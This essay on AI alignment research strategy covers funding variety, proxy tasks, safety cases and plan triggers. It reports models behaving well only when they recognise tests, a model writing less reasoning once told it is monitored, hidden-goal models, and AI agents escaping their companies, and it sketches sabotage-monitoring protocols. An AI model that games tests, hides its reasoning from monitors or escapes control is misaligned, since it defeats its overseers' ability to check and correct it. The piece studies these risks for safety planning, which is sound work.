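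Anthropic hoped interpretability would separate these two cases, and called it a "big, risky bet". In an early example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in alignment tests until researchers weakened its ability to recognise them. This is a small success for interpretability, but nobody has shown that the same method would expose a model hiding dangerous goals.

Anthropic has mostly followed the research part of its plan. It has continued with interpretability, found new ways to oversee models, and trained models to misbehave in order to study them. Its later list of recommended research directions is similarly varied.

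Anthropic less clearly followed the part about pessimistic scenarios. In 2023 it said it should always act as though it might be in one unless it had enough evidence that it wasn't. It also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if they met safety standards. But in February 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that stopping alone may achieve little if a less careful rival continues. Its research can still provide evidence for an alarm, but whether the company acts on that alarm now depends partly on its lead over rivals.

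### The Alignment Project

A public funder can support a wider range of work than a company because it doesn't have to use the results in its own products. The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, began in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called this a meaningful addition and compared it with about $12 million a year from Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area.

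UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round of grants, which drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their theories of change and budgets, and chose 60. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the successful projects came from eight countries. By then, new partners had raised total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

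That is an average of £450,000 per project, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million. Nobody could build and test a complete solution to alignment with a grant of that size, so almost all the work the programme funds is partial. The institute's alignment team addresses Wentworth's worry about parts that don't fit together by starting from the sketch of a safety case, which gives it at least a rough design for the whole.

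Three grants show how varied the projects are. In LawZero's project for Scientist AI, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, both in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember or deliberately forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network during training. Today's optimisers can produce good models, but researchers can't easily predict which of many possible models they will get. Their new method should follow a known probability distribution, which might let researchers steer training away from misaligned models.

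The institute says it assessed applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. These criteria are sensible for judging a single project, but they don't measure whether it would still succeed if the others failed, so sixty excellent projects could meet all of them and still share the same weakness.

Continuity of funding is also a problem. The institute expected to open a second round in summer 2026, but later said on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. If a promising project runs out of money before it produces results, the field loses some of its variety without having learned anything. Zollman argued for keeping rival methods going so that there would be time to gather evidence.

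### Different topics or different assumptions?

In Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, OpenAI's Mia Glaese explains her company's contribution by saying that the field needs independent teams "testing different assumptions and approaches". Funding different approaches is much easier than funding different assumptions. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* arranges its questions by academic discipline, from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that mathematicians and cognitive scientists can find problems suited to their skills. But researchers in both fields may still assume that advanced AI will be a language model.

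The institute's two main goals involve different assumptions. One is to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, and the other is to design systems that don't try to. Work towards the first could still be useful if all work towards the second failed.

The history of scalable oversight is less encouraging. Around 2018, safety researchers discussed three proposals for judging systems more capable than people: Christiano's amplification, Irving's debate, and Leike's recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants trained on human feedback help people judge more capable systems. Ngo thinks the three may have been equivalent. All three researchers went on to work on RLHF. Although the proposals were three separate agendas on paper, all of them would probably have failed if people had been unable to judge AI systems even with AI assistance.

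A particularly common assumption today is that future general and superhuman AI will largely be scaled-up versions of current models, so lessons from current models should carry over. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts this and also doubts that a safety method will work later if it shows no sign of working now. That doubt is reasonable for someone who accepts the assumption, but if every funder acted on it and the assumption proved false, nearly all the surviving agendas would fail together. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers concede that someone who expects a very different kind of AI should be less excited about almost all empirical safety work, including their own.

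The table gives one plausible reading of what several agendas most depend on.

| Work | Main assumption | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic interpretability | Dangerous AI will resemble today's language models | A new kind of AI |
| More predictable optimisers | Developers will keep training neural networks, and can afford a more predictable method | A method that works only on small models |
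| Rules and incentives for AI systems | AI systems respond to rules in ways that economists can model | Systems that can change or evade the rules |
| AI control | Safeguards can restrain a hostile AI while it does useful work | Systems too capable for the safeguards |
| Scientist AI | Companies will adopt a different design | Competition that favours agents |
| Natural abstractions | Very different minds share many concepts | An AI whose concepts people can't recognise |

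These differences are real, so the field is studying several ideas rather than one idea under many names. Some researchers also combine assumptions in new ways. Ngo, for example, hopes to use agent foundations to align neural networks that companies build without any theory of intelligence. This would not require companies to adopt the kind of transparent new design that MIRI looked for from 2017.

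But a list of agendas doesn't show how many people work on each. Soares was pleasantly surprised by how many of the proposals he reviewed had some bearing on the hard problems. He remained pessimistic because he thought most people were working on proposals that had none.

Staffing figures could help, but they are rough. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that pragmatic interpretability has the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. Its list of names includes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who presumably don't work on it full time. In 2022 Soares estimated that three to six people were doing one kind of foundational work supported by MIRI, and thought that fifty might have a much better chance. We can tell from such estimates that one agenda has far more people than another, but not whether moving ten people would help.

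Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks researchers do too much curiosity-driven science because they enjoy it, and wants the next person to choose something more practical. Ngo thinks the field has too little fundamental science. Both accept that there should be some of each, so they could agree on exactly how many people do each kind of work and still disagree about what the next person should do.

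Surveys of experts have a similar limitation. In 2025 Joe O'Brien and colleagues asked 53 specialists to assess 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. A funder can use such a ranking to learn what specialists consider important and to find neglected areas it has never heard of. But funders who choose only the areas with the highest average scores may fund very little variety. Suppose half the experts expect a new kind of AI and give a project on it 10 out of 10, while the other half expect language models and give it 0. The project averages 5, so it ranks below one that everyone scores at 6. If funders choose every project this way, they will have no research prepared for the new kind of AI that half their experts expect.

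Funders could avoid this by grouping the scores by each expert's beliefs about timelines, system design and the difficulty of alignment, then funding some of the projects each group rates highest. They could also ask every applicant which discovery would make their project worthless, and count how many give the same answer.

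## How can a research plan be kept open to correction?

A researcher may know which discovery would make her project worthless and still never look for it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent months of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders' scores on measures that gave little evidence of whether the autoencoders were useful. When the team changed direction in December 2025, it also described how it now tries to catch such mistakes sooner.

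### Proxy tasks

The team starts by choosing a "North Star", a real problem whose solution would help people prepare for general AI. Most of these problems concern future models, which nobody can study yet, so researchers also choose a proxy task, which they can measure on today's models. A proxy is good only if success on it would make them more confident of progress on the real problem. The autoencoder scores were not a good proxy because nobody knew how low the error had to be.

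The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers weakened the model's ability to recognise tests, its rate of bad behaviour in alignment tests rose from 0% to about 8%. Anthropic couldn't easily write more convincing tests, because the model could also recognise text written by another language model. The real problem is how to judge a model that knows when people are testing it, and the proxy task was to stop this model from treating the existing tests as tests.

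The true rate could still differ from both figures, because changing the model's activations may itself have caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's team doubts this but thinks it is worth checking. The model might also have been recognising fictional scenarios in general, not just tests. Still, Anthropic learned that it couldn't take the 0% as evidence of alignment, which was the most important thing to know before releasing the model.

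Proxy tasks can drift away from the real problem. A lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score very well and still miss every carefully planned deception. In one well-regarded exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues to discover it. The colleagues also had documents, a few of which revealed the goal, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

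The team recommends that researchers regularly try to break their own proxies, test them on different data, and replace any that stop tracking the real problem. One reviewer replied that this is sensible but gives researchers no way to notice the drift before they have wasted months. That objection seems right. A partial remedy is to keep a second proxy that nobody tries to improve. If a lie detector's score rises from 70% to 90% on the main test but stays at 55% on lies of another kind, the gain probably reflects something about the main test rather than about lying.

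Another critic worries that researchers will pursue measurable tasks at the expense of understanding. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but the results compete with those of simpler methods that ignore the internals, so projects survive because they improve a number and not because they explain anything. The team replies that a proxy task can test understanding. Researchers who think they know why a model does something can predict what will happen when they change part of it, then check. But a prediction about a small mechanism may be much easier to test than an explanation of the whole model, so the critic could still be right about which projects survive.

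### Time limits

Exploratory projects often have no proxy task at first, so the team limits how long they can continue without one. It aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction shows promise. Every few days, the researchers check whether they have found anything interesting. When the time is up, they look for a task on which their findings help, even if they hadn't thought of it before. If they can't find one, they may allow themselves one more fixed period, ideally after talking to someone outside the project.

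Richard Ngo's complaint about the team's approach applies most strongly to time limits, since two weeks is very little time for a fundamental discovery. The team accepts that the biggest discoveries may come from undirected work, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. It replies that researchers can treat a limit as a point to decide whether to go on, and that they can keep the problem but change their approach. Some work, such as developing a new kind of network, needs longer limits because each experiment takes longer.

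Whether a limit helps depends on how well people can tell good ideas from bad ones using early results. Suppose one idea in ten is good, a full project takes 26 weeks, and researchers drop every idea that doesn't look promising after two weeks. Suppose also that a fifth of the bad ideas look promising at that point.

| Policy | Average time per idea | Time per successful project |
|---|---|---|
| Finish every project | 26 weeks | 260 weeks |
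| Check after two weeks, when 80% of good ideas look promising | 8.2 weeks | 103 weeks |
| Check after two weeks, when 20% of good ideas look promising | 6.8 weeks | 340 weeks |

With these numbers, the check saves time if a good idea has more than about a 27% chance of looking promising after two weeks. A chance that high is plausible for an experiment on an existing model, but much less plausible for a theory of reasoning that might take years to produce its first useful result.

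The Anthropic team behind the Sonnet 4.5 work doesn't follow this method closely. Its leader, Jack Lindsey, prefers to pick an interesting behaviour and explore it freely until he understands it. He finds objective tasks useful mostly as a final check. Google DeepMind's team regards his group as unusually successful and thinks its record justifies looser limits, but doesn't expect most researchers to do as well under them.

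### Working backwards from a safety case

The argument in a safety case can connect the projects in a research agenda. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute looks for research problems in the gaps in such arguments. Connecting projects this way also makes an agenda easier to correct, because people can see which projects lose their purpose when one step of the argument fails.

For example, a company might want to use a model trained by debate as a research assistant. It would need to argue that the model won't sabotage the research.

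| Step in the argument | Research that supports it | What to do if the step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges usually reward honest arguments | Test judges on hard questions with known answers | Change the rules of the debate |
| Training produces a model that argues honestly | Search for situations where the trained model deceives the judge | Change the training, or drop debate |
| The model stays honest while it works | Check its honesty throughout long tasks | Give it shorter tasks |
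| Its remaining errors can't add up to a disaster | Estimate how many errors the work can tolerate | Use it only for less dangerous work |

Researchers can also use the argument to choose what to do next. Suppose the first step has a 40% chance of being true, the other three have 90% each, and all four are independent. The whole argument has a 29% chance of holding. If researchers find a better form of debate that raises the first step to 60%, the total rises to 44%. Raising one of the other steps to 95% brings the total only to 31%, even if that research is easier and produces better papers.

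The most serious weakness of this approach is that the argument may leave out the step that fails. Researchers had discussed for years whether models might recognise tests, but there was hardly any sign of it before 2025. A safety case written before then could easily have used good test results as evidence without adding that the model must not know it is being tested. The argument could then have failed even if research had supported every written step. After each new kind of failure, researchers should therefore ask which step it would have broken, and add a step if none covers it.

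A safety case for a finished product may also come too late. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, date the first escapes of AI agents inside OpenAI to May 2026, two months before agents began attacking other companies. They are campaigning against superhuman AI, so they have a reason to emphasise such events. But the order matters because, if a model can do harm during training or testing, its developer needs a safety case before training starts.

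Such a case is harder to make because nobody can examine a model that doesn't exist yet. The evidence has to come from earlier models, smaller training runs, and checks on the new model when it is only partly trained. For example, one step in the case might be that the model can't reach the internet from the computers used for training. Researchers could test this by having an existing agent try to get out, and the company could agree to stop the run if the new model ever gets out. Security research would then support a specific step in an alignment plan.

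### Writing down what would end a plan

Google DeepMind lists five assumptions about AI progress that its plan depends on. Such a list is even more useful if researchers also write down which observation would make them change the plan and what they would do next. They can decide this better before they have spent two years on the work.

Plans that rely on monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of harmful intent are a good current example. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that such monitoring became less reliable in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of it. A monitor can't catch harmful intent that never appears in the text, though people can still learn something from what a model does write.

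A research team that relied on written reasoning could have prepared for this with a short entry in its plan:

| Part of the entry | What the team could have written |
|---|---|
| Assumption | A monitor that reads the model's reasoning catches at least 95% of attempted sabotage |
| Test | Each month, set up 100 harmless opportunities for sabotage that the model is known to take, and tell it that someone is reading its reasoning |
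| Trigger | The monitor misses more than ten of the 100 |
| Fallback | Check the model's actions instead, limit what it can reach, and withdraw it from work where this isn't enough |
| Person responsible | A named manager with the power to withdraw the model |

The numbers are only illustrative, but without a number the team could treat each small decline as acceptable. The team should also measure how much the model writes when it hasn't heard about a monitor, since a large difference between the two conditions would be a warning even if the monitor still caught everything.

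The fallback must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. Rodriguez reports that Astra also recognised tests around half the time, so the company's two main ways of checking the model had weakened together. Suppose behavioural tests and reviews of written reasoning each miss 10% of dangerous models. If their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. But if 5% of dangerous models can detect when people are watching and fool both checks, at least 5% get past.

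Looking at a model's activations is a better fallback in this respect, because the model doesn't control them in the way it controls what it writes. The work on Sonnet 4.5 suggests it can help. However, researchers have to develop a fallback before they need it, because a method that takes two years to develop won't be ready if the trigger gives three months' warning.

Somebody also has to act when the trigger is reached. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI released Astra even though its testers had warned that they could not judge the model's safety. She argues that companies can't slow down by themselves, though she credits OpenAI with pausing its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and do more tests. She also notes that in 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar requirements. Researchers can't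 count on a company to respond to their triggers as they would like, but they can decide beforehand when they will stop improving a monitor and start working on its replacement.

### Reconsidering projects in 2026

The incidents of 2026 made many people ask whether their plans still made sense. Zvi attended the AI conference The Curve and reports in *The Curve Bends You* that employees of AI companies were badly frightened after the Hugging Face attack and the events around it. He says the companies feared that AI was moving too fast for them even to deal with the known faults of current models. If so, plans to hand alignment research to AI have a problem at the first step, because they need current models to be reasonably trustworthy.

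In October, 80,000 Hours (2026) published eight strategic updates by Rob Wiblin for staff at AI companies whose projects might have been "overtaken by events". He told them to ask whether their current project was their best opportunity to delay recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, or to stop it from going disastrously wrong. If it wasn't, he wanted them to move immediately.

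Other people questioned plans that take years to produce results. The forum essay *policy career planning* says that planning on a six-year PhD means assuming the field will look much the same at the end and still be hiring. Its author no longer believes this, partly because AI agents have now broken out of their own companies and attacked other companies. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez says she used to answer "maybe" when people asked whether they should move into AI safety. By the end of November she was urging them to do it because she thought 2027 might be the last year most people could make a difference, though she says there may be more time.

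These are mostly appeals to change plans, and it is too early to know how many technical researchers have done so or whether their new projects are better. OpenAI's pause of a few weeks was also too short to make much difference to most research, though it could have disrupted a project that needed the next model by a certain date.

### The cost of changing too often

People who reconsider their plans after every piece of news may never finish anything. A new project usually starts slowly because researchers have to learn the subject and build tools. If switching costs *c* months and the work has to be useful within *T* months, the new project has to be better than the old one by a factor of:

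*T* ÷ (*T* − *c*)

If switching projects takes three months of work time and there are three years left, the new project only has to be 9% more valuable per month to make up for the lost time. If there is one year left, it has to be 33% more valuable. People who expect short timelines therefore have reason to abandon work that can't be ready in time, but also to stay with useful work when the alternative is only slightly better. Wiblin's advice to move immediately makes most sense for people whose present project no longer has a plausible way to help.

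Triggers can also go off by mistake. Suppose the monitor in the earlier example catches 95% of sabotage, but the team tests it only 20 times a month and treats three or more misses as a failure. The chance of a false alarm is about 8% each month and 61% over a year. With 100 tests a month and up to ten misses allowed, the chance over a year falls to about 13%, and the test detects a real decline much more reliably. The team could instead keep the 20 tests but wait for two bad months in a row before acting. This lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 6% over a year, but delays the response to a real failure by at least a month. That delay might be acceptable for a research project but not for a model already doing dangerous work.

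It is also hard to know which way to change a plan. In early 2025 one writer argued that recent events were a reason for safety researchers to join leading AI companies, partly because outsiders might lose access to the best models. A commenter replied that the previous year's evidence supported the opposite conclusion, since openly available models had come closer to the best ones and most researchers inside companies seemed worse placed to do research than those outside.

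In November 2026, many people sharply shortened their timelines after METR's report on how fast AI was accelerating AI research. In *AI #194*, Zvi agreed that the danger was real but thought there had been "too much updating", only some of which made up for people updating too slowly before. He advised readers to prepare for both enormous disruption in 2027 and a fairly normal world in 2029. A research group could do this by moving some people to urgent work and keeping others on three-year projects, so that it wouldn't have to reorganise everyone again if the next report was more reassuring.

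Dropping a research direction does less harm if the team also writes down what would make it return. Less than a year after Google DeepMind moved away from the more ambitious work of reverse-engineering neural networks, other researchers claimed that individual neurons mostly have a single meaning and that labeling them one by one was feasible. Zvi, in *AI #191*, thought the first reactions exaggerated the result but still lowered his estimate of how difficult interpretability would be. If the claim holds up, it removes part of the reason for giving up reverse-engineering. A team that had named such a result beforehand could now test it on its own models without reopening the whole argument about whether it should have stopped.
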